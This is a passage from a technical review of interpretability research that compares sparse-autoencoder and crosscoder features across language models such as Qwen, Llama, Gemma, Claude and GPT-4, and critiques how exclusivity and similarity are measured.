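| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Suppressing it stops refusals; strengthening it makes the model refuse a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Strengthening it makes the model call itself ChatGPT |

The copyright latent controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses to provide protected text, not whether it can reproduce it. With the latent suppressed, the model usually invented the passage. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance, but earlier work had led them to expect the ideological ones. They found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek's model too, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not a fully independent replication.

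### How they tested exclusivity

There is no agreed list of exclusive latents to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear stitch between the two models, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to map a latent's decoder direction from its own model to the other. They then steered each model with its version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the changes in behaviour were, from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the 500 latents per model ranked most exclusive in a standard crosscoder. All the latents in the table above scored 5.

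A high score can also result from a poor translation. One Llama latent that scored 5, the highest score, responds to floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced text about island resorts, while steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat "the user is the user". The translated direction disrupted Qwen, so this result doesn't show that Qwen lacks a representation of floating islands. Other latents that scored 5 respond to hiking trails, severe winter weather, wedding customs and the web framework Django, all of which both models presumably represent.

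The formula for translating a latent's direction $d$ may add to the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken write the translated direction as $Wd + b$, where $b$ is the stitch's offset. The offset is needed to map activations, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel out. Including it would add the same vector to every translated direction and make some shared latents seem exclusive to one model.

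The researchers also steered the two main ideological latents at a range of strengths on 30 prompts. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. This confirms that the latents control the behaviour in their own models, but the weak effect in the other model depends on the same kind of translation.

### Why an exclusive latent may be an artefact

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of their exclusive latents do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The design makes this likely because it reserves about 6,550 latents for each model, however many exclusive features that model has. If Qwen had only 100 features that Llama lacked, the other 6,450 latents would still be trained to reduce Qwen's reconstruction error, which they could do by capturing features that Llama also has.

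The same would happen on Llama's side, so some features should appear twice, once in each reserved set. Jiralerspong and Bricken found such duplicates for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Both models refused prompts on such subjects in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. That is possible, but surplus reserved latents would produce the same duplicates even if the mechanisms were the same.

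On their artificial data, the dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard one, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept at all. The researchers consider this acceptable for a safety audit because later tests can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a missed feature. However, the false positives mean that the number of reserved latents cannot be used as a count of differences when estimating how much two models share.

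One way to filter the candidates is to retrain the dictionary with different random seeds. In three runs, the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time. The latent for American exceptionalism and narrower latents about Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two runs, and a latent about the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one. Retrained dictionaries differ even when the model is unchanged, so a latent that appears in only one run is weak evidence of a difference between models.

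The evidence that the ideological latents are specific to one model is stronger than for most latents. They control behaviour on which the models visibly differ, and Jiralerspong and Bricken found no American exceptionalism latent exclusive to Qwen and no latent for alignment with the Chinese government exclusive to Llama. Even so, they limit their claim to the models' representations. Llama can contain information about the Chinese government's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's.

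### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all of every layer for every token. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a five-layer model of each kind on about 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories, with the same number of parameters active per token. They then trained a crosscoder on the third layer of both models.

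The researchers counted a latent as shared if the shorter of its two decoder directions was at least 60% as long as the other. By this measure, 18,940 latents were shared, 3,226 were exclusive to the dense model and 910 were exclusive to the mixture of experts. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, because the latents did not form the three separate clusters that usually appear when a crosscoder compares a model with its own fine-tuned version.

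Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features than the dense model. The latents exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. A latent that fires on more text is usually less specialised, so this is evidence against the claim that the mixture of experts learns more specialised features. The researchers had not yet examined what the latents respond to.

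The method may also have misclassified shared features. Two independently trained models have no common axes, so even a feature they share perfectly would normally have unrelated directions in the two spaces. In a first attempt with a standard crosscoder, many latents had similar decoder lengths in both models, but their two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstated how much the models share, though shared features would normally give the same result.

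As a remedy, they designated some latents as shared and forced each to have the same direction in both models. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same coordinates. For independently trained models, this constraint makes the designated latents fit common features poorly and could push some of those features into the exclusive groups. Comparing two dense models trained from different seeds would show how many exclusive latents arise without a difference in architecture. Until someone runs that comparison, the 4,136 exclusive latents cannot be attributed to the mixture-of-experts architecture.

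## Feature families that recur in the dictionaries of large models

Most of the comparisons so far used models that anyone can run. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are commercial models whose activations only their developers can read. Their dictionaries are far larger, but outsiders know the contents mainly from examples the developers chose to describe. Together with findings from open models, these examples suggest that some broad kinds of feature recur across models, even where nobody can match individual latents.

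### Production-scale and open dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They describe latents for people, places, code and abstract subjects such as deception. Many respond to one concept in several languages, and some also fire on images, although the dictionaries were trained on text alone. Gao and colleagues also found GPT-4 latents that respond to a concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they warn that many of their latents' activations don't fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

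Researchers have also released dictionaries for open models. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope appeared in 2024, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers seven models and mostly documents practical uses, such as detecting toxic text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues describe a separate set of dictionaries for Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions, and use some of the latents to make the models refuse requests.

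| Dictionaries | Date | Models | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| OpenAI's | June 2024 | GPT-4 | One, five sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 family | All | 16,384 in Lan and colleagues' comparison |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1-8B | All | 32,768 in Lan and colleagues' comparison |
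| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,768 to 131,072 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | All in the two smaller models, some in the largest | About 16,000 or 65,000 for Qwen3-1.7B |

The totals overstate how many latents are in use. About 65% of the latents in Claude's largest dictionary did not fire once on 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. Only 7% of GPT-4's latents were dead by the same standard, which leaves about 15 million. Qwen-Scope's count for Qwen3-8B reaches the millions only when summed across layers, with 36 layers of 65,536 latents making about 2.4 million.

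The series of releases shows that dictionary learning finds interpretable latents in every model family tried, but it doesn't establish whether the latents are the same across families. He et al. take the releases as a sign that dictionaries reveal general properties of language models.

### Neighbourhoods and lineages

One kind of feature family is a neighbourhood, a group of latents with similar decoder directions. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both also in San Francisco, close to Claude's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

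A lineage is a broad latent and the finer latents it splits into in larger dictionaries. For example, Claude's smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle-sized dictionary has two, and the largest has eleven.

Lineages usually lie within a neighbourhood, because the finer latents keep similar directions. But a neighbourhood can contain latents without an ancestor. Claude's two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes near the San Francisco latent, and the smallest has nothing similar. A lineage is not always a tree, because latents can merge as well as split. Bricken and colleagues found both when they traced latents for mathematical and scientific prose through three dictionaries of a one-layer model.

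### Encodings and code errors

Base64 features are the best-documented family in small models. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their latents for base64, hexadecimal strings and capital letters resembled neurons they had already found in other one-layer models, which used an activation function designed to make neurons more specific. A base64 latent appeared so regularly that they used it to check whether a dictionary had trained properly.

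The evidence for GPT-4 is less direct. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, including telling base64 from ordinary training text. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. On average across the tasks, GPT-4's latents predicted the answers better than individual coordinates of its residual stream did. A good score on the base64 task would show that some latent separates base64 from ordinary training text, but that latent might also respond to other random-looking strings.

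Templeton and colleagues give detailed evidence that one latent in Claude represents code errors. The latent fires on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and array overflow. When they strengthened the latent, Claude reported an error in correct code. When they suppressed it, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

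The error latent is unusual even within Claude. It was the researchers' only concrete example of a code latent that spans many languages. Other code latents carried over from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to Haskell. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence about only one latent in one model. Showing that the family recurs would require running the same tests on latents from other models.

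### Languages and scripts

Bricken and colleagues found latents for German and French in their one-layer models, and these resembled latents in earlier studies of other models. *Qwen-Scope* gives two examples from Qwen3. Latent 6159 in one dictionary responds to Chinese, and suppressing it removed stray Chinese from an answer to an English prompt. Latent 36398 responds to classical Chinese, and strengthening it gave a modern story a classical style.

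The Qwen researchers also compared language latents across five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They gave every latent $s$ a score for each language $L$:

$$v_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the latent's average firing strength on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average on all other languages. The highest-scoring latents became the language's latents. The researchers then studied cases in which a model switched to Chinese without being asked. In all five models, the Chinese latent's input rose over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching rarer, while subtracting another language's direction had almost no effect.

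This is better evidence of a recurring family than a collection of examples, because the same rule chose the latents in every model and the same experiment tested them. The selection alone proves little, since some latent must always score highest, but the effect on switching was not guaranteed. The experiment does not show whether the five latents fire on the same Chinese text, so their activation correlations could still be low.

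Another family consists of latents that respond to one concept in many languages. In every language the researchers show, including Korean, Russian and Greek, Claude's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge had the highest average activation on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. Such examples prove that multilingual latents exist but don't measure how common they are.

*Qwen-Scope* has more systematic data on this. For each of 13 languages, the researchers ranked latents by how much more often they fired on toxic than on clean text, then compared the top ten. The lists overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers, and much less between distant languages. In these models, at least, a concept's latents are partly shared between languages and partly language-specific. "Multilingual features" in Claude, GPT-4 and Qwen may therefore differ considerably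 in how many languages they cover.

### Places, people and emotions

Bricken and colleagues compared the latents of a one-layer transformer with the neurons for world regions, famous people and emotions that Goh and colleagues had found in models trained on images and text. The transformer had latents for Australia, Canada, Africa, and Israel and Palestine, but Bricken and colleagues call the resemblance vague because these latents mainly predict place names where the grammar calls for one. Its latents for people were narrow. One somewhat resembled a neuron for Donald Trump, but most responded to a name and predicted the words likely to follow. Bricken and colleagues found no clear counterpart to the emotion neurons.

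Claude has stronger candidates for all of these. Its latents for Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland often fire on descriptions of the country as well as its name, and those for Abraham Lincoln and Margaret Thatcher also fire on relevant history. Another latent responds to sadness, crying and grief. In a test prompt where a character, John, wanted to be alone, this latent helped Claude predict that he felt sad rather than happy.

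The one-layer model may have lacked the missing families because it was too simple to represent them, or because its dictionary was too small. Claude differs from it in both respects, so we can't tell these explanations apart by comparing the two models. A family's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the family is specific to another model.

### Days and months in a circle

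The shape of some neighbourhoods can be checked. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A location whose latitude and longitude vary independently would therefore be reducible, as would a set of dog breeds with a separate direction for each.

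A dictionary usually uses many latents to represent a circular feature. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to fire at most points on it. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training tends to produce several latents that each cover part of the circle and have similar decoder directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the main directions of each reconstruction.

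In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this produced circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles for days and months. The paper also reports that Llama 3 8B uses such circles to do arithmetic with days and months, but that evidence comes from altering the model's activations directly, without a dictionary.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged activations over simple sentences and found the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. This supports the claim that the arrangement recurs, but they dispute what it represents. When they moved Llama's activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's later behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Activations from about 33,000 excerpts of web text fell into seven clusters, with few activations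 between them.

Engels and colleagues reported that early and late times of day move a weekday's representation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from times of day. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour that Llama predicted.

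Each dictionary could divide a continuous ring of weekdays differently, because the ring has no natural dividing points, whereas seven separate states divide naturally into one latent per day. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the states are separate, latents for individual weekdays should reappear fairly reliably when researchers retrain a sufficiently large dictionary.

### Why a family can recur when its members do not

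Suppose one dictionary has a latent for each day of the week, and another has only two, for weekdays and weekends. Assume the seven days are equally common in the text and every latent fires at strength 1. The Monday latent then correlates with the weekday latent at about $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, and the Saturday latent correlates with the weekend latent at about $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The average best correlation for the seven latents is only 0.52. But the total firing strengths of the two families are identical, so they correlate at 1. These totals cannot show whether the second model distinguishes Monday from Tuesday.

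How a feature family splits can also depend on the tokenizer. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent for letters and another for digits. The two predict much the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. This reason for the split would not apply to a model whose tokenizer always separates digits, even if the model represented base64 just as well.

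Dictionary size matters most for rare members of a family. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents in Claude's dictionaries. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly once per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once per 12 million for the largest. A city mentioned once per 4 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest, even though both dictionaries were trained on the same model.

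Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The researchers point out that a dictionary can still carry information about a concept without its own latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If another dictionary had a latent for the city itself, neither of the two broader latents would match it well.

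### Why similar descriptions are weak evidence

Templeton and colleagues say they chose their main examples for being easy to interpret, and that the examples do not represent the dictionaries as a whole. With 12 to 15 million live latents to search, researchers can probably find one for almost any common subject. A list of successful searches is therefore weak evidence of how much two dictionaries share unless it also includes the failed searches.

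Latents with similar descriptions can also fire very differently. Gao and colleagues found a "repetition" latent in several GPT-2 small dictionaries. It fires most strongly on repeated phrases and series of dates or numbers, but it is active on about 20% of all tokens, often for no apparent reason. *Qwen-Scope* describes repetition latents in Qwen3-8B and plots one whose activation rises sharply when the model gets stuck in a loop and stays near zero in an ordinary answer.

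As a rough illustration, suppose that both latents were simply on or off, and that the Qwen latent fired on 1% of tokens and the GPT-2 latent fired on all of these too. Their correlation would be only about 0.2, and Wang and colleagues' matched latents were usually uninterpretable at around that level.

Even within one dictionary, a description may fit more than one latent. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model describe 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2, then grouped the latents by the similarity of their descriptions. At least six of the descriptions they print are for bullets, arrows and other decorative symbols that mark menus or lists. Grouping by description is a practical way to survey a large dictionary, but using it to match two models could pair any of these six latents with any similar latent in the other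 model.

### What a systematic comparison would need

A fair comparison would fix its list of families in advance, run the same text through every model, and record any families it failed to find. It would compare each family's combined firing as well as individual latents. It would also need retrained dictionaries to set a ceiling and random groups of latents to set a floor. Gao and colleagues' 61 tasks could serve as a starting list, although they caution that such a list presupposes which features are natural.

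Parts of this exist for open models. Lan and colleagues scored the geometry of concept groups within model families, and the study of language switching applied one rule to five models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates 44 released dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models and six for Qwen3-8B on the same Wikipedia text, but it measures how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations, not which features they contain.

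The same paper describes differences in data preparation that would complicate a comparison of features. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations, most of which occur at the first token, but doesn't specify the threshold. Gao and colleagues always found a latent for the first token among the three most active in their GPT-2 small dictionaries. If the other collections lack such a latent, these exclusions could be the reason.

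Outsiders cannot carry out even the first step for Claude and GPT-4. OpenAI released a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary but released dictionaries only for GPT-2 small. Anthropic withheld Claude's size and other details for safety and competitive reasons. The companies could allow a comparison without releasing their models by publishing how strongly each latent fires on a public text. Fewer than 300 latents fire on a typical token in Claude's dictionaries, so 1 million tokens would produce fewer than 300 million numbers per dictionary, which is small enough to share.

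## How similarity changes with model size and training data

Broad feature families recur in Claude, GPT-4 and small open models, but this doesn't show whether dictionaries become less similar as the models' sizes or training texts diverge. Testing that would require many pairs of models that differ in only one respect, and most published pairs differ in several.

### Pairs of models by size

The table orders model pairs by the ratio of their parameter counts. The SVCCA scores come from Lan and colleagues, the average correlations from Wang and colleagues, and the median correlation from Ognev and colleagues.

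| Models | Size ratio | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 25 and 25 | 65,536 and 32,768 | SVCCA 0.3 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version | 1 | 12 and 12 | 16,384 | SVCCA 0.84 |
| Pythia-160M and a reseeded copy | 1 | Best match in any layer | 24,576 | Average best correlation 0.725 |
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | 1.2 | Best match in any layer | 24,576 | Average best correlation 0.681 |
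| Four models from four developers | 1 to 1.7 | 85% of the way through | 32,768 | Median best correlation 0.43 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 2.3 | 2 and 3 | 32,768 | SVCCA 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | 11 and 21 | 16,384 | SVCCA 0.70 |

The SVCCA scores do not fall as the size ratio rises. The lowest and highest scores both come from pairs of equal-sized models, so other factors must matter at least as much as size. The Llama score is based on a single late layer, two different types of dictionary and only about 7% of the matches, while the score for Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version is based on about half of the matches. Layer 3 of Pythia-160m is just outside the block of layers that best match Pythia-70m, whereas layers 11 and 21 of the Gemma 2 models match well.

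The correlations cannot replace the missing SVCCA scores, because the two measures often give conflicting results and nobody has a rule for converting one into the other. The correlations in the table are also not comparable with each other, because Wang and colleagues matched each latent with a partner from any layer, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model.

Even with consistent scores, a single curve could not show how similarity changes with size, because the size ratio between two models and their overall size are separate variables. Wang and colleagues' scores were higher for models with 2.8 billion parameters than for small ones. Chen and colleagues' transferred dictionary left less variance unexplained in Gemma-2-9B than in Pythia-160m, although the two Gemma models differ more in size than the two Pythia models. Two large models that differ fourfold in size might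 therefore be more similar than two small ones that differ twofold. Every size ratio in the table is below ten, so applying feature labels from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 100 billion would mean extrapolating far beyond these results.

*Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, a 2023 student project at MIT, compared the first layers of Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m and found that latents correlated more strongly between models closer in size. The project trained dictionaries on the models' MLP outputs, using 100 million tokens of web text for each. The dictionaries used in the comparison had eight latents per dimension.

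Three models make only three pairs, so the pair furthest apart would have the lowest score one time in three by chance. The number of latents in this design also grows with model size, from 4,096 for Pythia-70m to 6,144 for Pythia-160m. The students suggest that smaller dictionaries may lack some of the features in larger ones, which would lower the score even if the models were identical. Random weights also gave a correlation of about 0.40, which leaves less room for a real effect to show.

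None of these studies fits a curve to similarity against size, and recent papers that cover several model sizes measure other things. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examines only Pythia-160M and 410M, trained on one corpus, so it is unclear whether its findings extend to other scales. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether a latent's label still fits when the text changes language, script or wording. The main pattern holds in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but latents could behave similarly in this way even if no latent in one model had a counterpart in another.

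### The ceiling also changes with size

The ceiling set by retrained dictionaries may depend on model size. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. It matched their decoder directions one to one, with the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. The table shows the share of directions that matched for three training texts: the Pile, the web collection FineWeb, and text that each model generated itself.

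| Model | Active latents per token | Learning rate | The Pile | FineWeb | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 48 | 0.0002 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48 | 0.0002 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64 | 0.0003 | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 0.0001 | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 0.00006 | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Among the Llama models, the share falls from 58% to 11% on the Pile. If a cross-model score fell by a similar factor between small and large model pairs, the dictionaries alone could explain the drop.

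Size is probably not the only cause, because the researchers also adjusted the learning rate and the number of active latents for each model. The learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each training step, correlates with the results almost as strongly as size does. With a low rate and a similar amount of data, a dictionary may still resemble its random starting point when training ends, so dictionaries trained from different seeds would be less similar. The 8B dictionaries had the lowest rate and were trained on 150 million tokens, only 50 million more than the others.

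Two comparisons support this reading. GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B differ about eightfold in size but have the same learning rate and nearly the same share. Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B differ only twofold in size, but the researchers halved the learning rate for the larger model, and the share on self-generated text dropped from 71% to 29%. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement for Llama 3 8B, at 30%, although they used a stricter rule and a dictionary with eight times as many latents. This comparison is rough because their dictionary was for an MLP layer.

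Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the highest learning rate but only the third-highest share. Its larger number of active latents might explain this, because Lim and colleagues found that agreement fell as that number rose. Separating these influences would require training each dictionary until its agreement across seeds stopped rising.

### Single-word latents become rarer

Comparing the kinds of latents in each model's dictionary avoids the need to match individual latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that latents that respond to a single word become much rarer as models grow, based on 3.5 million latents in five models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to extend this analysis to 3.9 million latents in six models.

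A latent counts as single-word if the 20 tokens on which it fires most strongly meet two conditions. The second-highest firing strength must be at most 70% of the highest, and at least 60% of the tokens must be the same complete word, ignoring capitalization. By this rule, single-word latents make up 1.48% of latents in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B.

The two Gemma models make the cleanest comparison because they share a tokenizer and have dictionaries of the same type and size. GPT-2's dictionaries are of a different type and have 24,576 latents per layer instead of 16,384. It is also unclear whether all the shares were calculated the same way. GPT-2's 364 single-word latents come from all 12 layers, but its 1.48% share is that count divided by the size of one layer's dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, however, the share for the first layer alone (0.50%) is higher than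 the share for the whole model (0.47%).

The dictionary recipe has a larger effect than model size. At 8 to 9 billion parameters, Gemma Scope's dictionaries have about 46 times the share of Llama Scope's, whereas the share falls roughly tenfold from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. Part of the 46-fold gap comes from the detection method, because Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU changed the firing strengths. A search instead for latents whose decoder directions closely match one token's embedding found 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B. Eight types of dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had shares between 0.92% and 0.99%, about twice Gemma Scope's figure for that model.

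The words that get their own latents also differ between models. None of GPT-2's 364 single-word latents is for the same word as any of Gemma's, although 24% have a Gemma counterpart with a similar description. Gemma-2-2B has about 77 single-word latents and Gemma-2-9B about 23. If each dictionary's words were drawn at random from the same 10,000, we would expect roughly one to three in common with GPT-2's, so finding none is close to what chance would produce. This does not show that the models represent different words, because some words may have a latent in both models that passes the thresholds in only one.

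The decline in single-word latents has little direct effect on average similarity. Wang and colleagues found that latents for individual tokens tend to correlate most strongly with their partners, so losing them should lower the average. But if 1.48% of a dictionary's latents were replaced by ones that correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.95, the average would drop by only $0.0148 \times 0.35 \approx 0.005$.

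### What larger models add

Larger models probably have more semantic features for narrow subjects and for words in particular contexts. The decline in single-word latents is consistent with this. If a larger model represents more distinctions but its dictionary stays the same size, fewer latents should be left for single words. Chen and colleagues suggested something similar to explain which latents transferred well.

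*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that the number of features grows with model size in four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the researchers also let more latents fire per token in models with wider activations. This can increase the number of latents a dictionary uses even if the model has no more features, so the count may partly reflect this setting.

If large models contain most of a small model's features and many others, a small model's latents would usually have matches in the large model, but many of the large model's latents would have none in the small one. Testing this requires dictionaries that capture the same share of their own models' features. If the dictionaries are the same size, the larger model's might omit some simple features that the smaller model's includes, because it has more features to represent with the same number of latents. If the larger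 model's dictionary is much bigger, its size alone would produce the asymmetry, as it would between two dictionaries for a single model.

This effect of dictionary size can be strong. In one layer of GPT-2 small, 89% of the latents in a TopK dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a dictionary of 12,288, but only 26% of the latents in the larger dictionary had a close match in the smaller one. One-to-one matching could not have exceeded 25% in that direction, because the smaller dictionary is a quarter of the size of the larger one. An asymmetry between two models means little unless it is larger than this.

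### Dictionary width

Lan and colleagues found no noticeable trend in their geometric scores when they varied dictionary width. They compared a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Pythia-70m with one of about 24,000 for Pythia-160m, then doubled both widths. SVCCA was moderately high at some layers in both comparisons, while RSA was very low. They found the same result when they compared dictionaries of different widths for Pythia-70m alone.

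This is weak evidence that dictionary width doesn't matter. Two settings are hardly enough to show a trend, and the researchers trained all these dictionaries on only 100 million tokens. Within Pythia-70m, filtering left just 3.5% of the matches between dictionaries with 16,000 and 32,000 latents, and 3.9% between those with 32,000 and 64,000. The scores therefore describe a small and probably unusual part of each dictionary.

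In the one-layer story model, where far more matches survived, dictionary width did affect similarity before filtering. The two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained with different seeds, had an SVCCA of 0.73 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. With 8,192 latents, the scores were 0.84 and 0.87. Filtering raised all four to 0.94. A wider dictionary may therefore contain more latents without good counterparts, which the filter removes.

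The share of matched latents shows a clearer trend. For GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on OpenWebText, the share of latents that recurred under a new seed fell from 83% with 3,072 latents to 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288. With TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the share was 71% for both smaller sizes and 56% for the largest. So the number of latents affects what share recur, even though the geometry of the best matches may stay the same. A comparison across model sizes has to control for this, whether it keeps the number of latents fixed or scales it with the model.

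### Different pretraining text

Two models of the same size and design may still differ because they learned from different text. The most direct comparison again comes from the MIT project. Pythia has regular versions and "deduped" versions, whose training text leaves out duplicated documents. The students matched decoder directions between the two versions and found an average best cosine of about 0.4 in the first layer, against a baseline of around 0.15. The similarity was lower than they had expected and among their lowest results.

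That doesn't show that removing duplicates changed the features, because separately trained models don't share axes. Surprisingly, the cosine was still above the baseline. The models or the dictionaries may have started from the same random weights, or the coordinates of the activation space may not be wholly arbitrary. Activation correlation would have been a better measure, ideally with a comparison between two regular Pythia models that differ only in their seeds.

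Models from different developers differ more in their training text, but they also differ in many other ways. SharedSAE learned a common dictionary for models from four developers, which suggests that differences in pretraining data do not prevent one, although web collections overlap a great deal. The ideological latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen and Llama could plausibly come from training data. But the developers also tuned these models after pretraining, and the comparison does not show which stage produced the latents.

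Monolingual models would provide a much sharper test of how training data affects similarity. In a 2025 abstract that contains no results, Zhou and Salhan propose training dictionaries on models that have the same architecture and training budget but were each trained on a single language. They would align the latents by activation correlation and look for features that appear in every language.

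The alignment would be difficult because the same text is not useful input for both a French model and a Korean model. One could use translated sentences and record each latent's highest activation per sentence instead of its activation on each token. A latent for medicine could then match across languages. But two latents that respond to different words in the same sentences would also match, and grammatical features that work differently in the two languages might not. A low score would therefore have several possible explanations, but a high score on varied sentences would be strong evidence that the shared features do not depend on shared training text.

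### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of texts, for example to make it follow instructions. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so we should expect the two to have similar features. High agreement between them shows that features persist through further training, but it doesn't show that models trained independently learn the same features.

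Lan and colleagues compared layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with the same layer of its instruct version. About half of the matches survived filtering, and those that did had an SVCCA of 0.84 and an RSA of 0.25, compared with 0.008 and 0.0004 for random pairings. The SVCCA is higher than for any pair of separately trained models they compared. The RSA is only slightly higher than the 0.195 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, so the distances between latents still agree only weakly.

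Another comparison covered layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B and the same layers of its instruct version. Across all combinations of layers, 16–34% of matches were kept. SVCCA was higher for layers that were closer together, and RSA was low except between corresponding layers. The agreement between corresponding layers may be inflated because Gemma Scope's dictionaries started from the same random seed. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's axes, so dictionaries with the same starting weights could easily learn the same latents.

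A more demanding test is to apply a base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model without further training. This worked fairly well for Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics. Explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58, but replacing the activations with reconstructions raised next-token loss by almost the same amount in both models (0.15 and 0.16). In a sample of 1,000 latents, firing strengths in the two models had an average correlation of 0.96.

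In the same test, a dictionary trained on Gemma-1-2B failed on a version of the model fine-tuned on Python code. Explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27, so the reconstruction error was about 11 times the variance of the activations. The added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21. The average correlation of firing strengths was 0.39, although about 10% of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8. The Python version was fine-tuned from the instruct model, so it had an extra round of training, but the dictionary already fails on the instruct model, whose weights differ unusually widely from the base model's.

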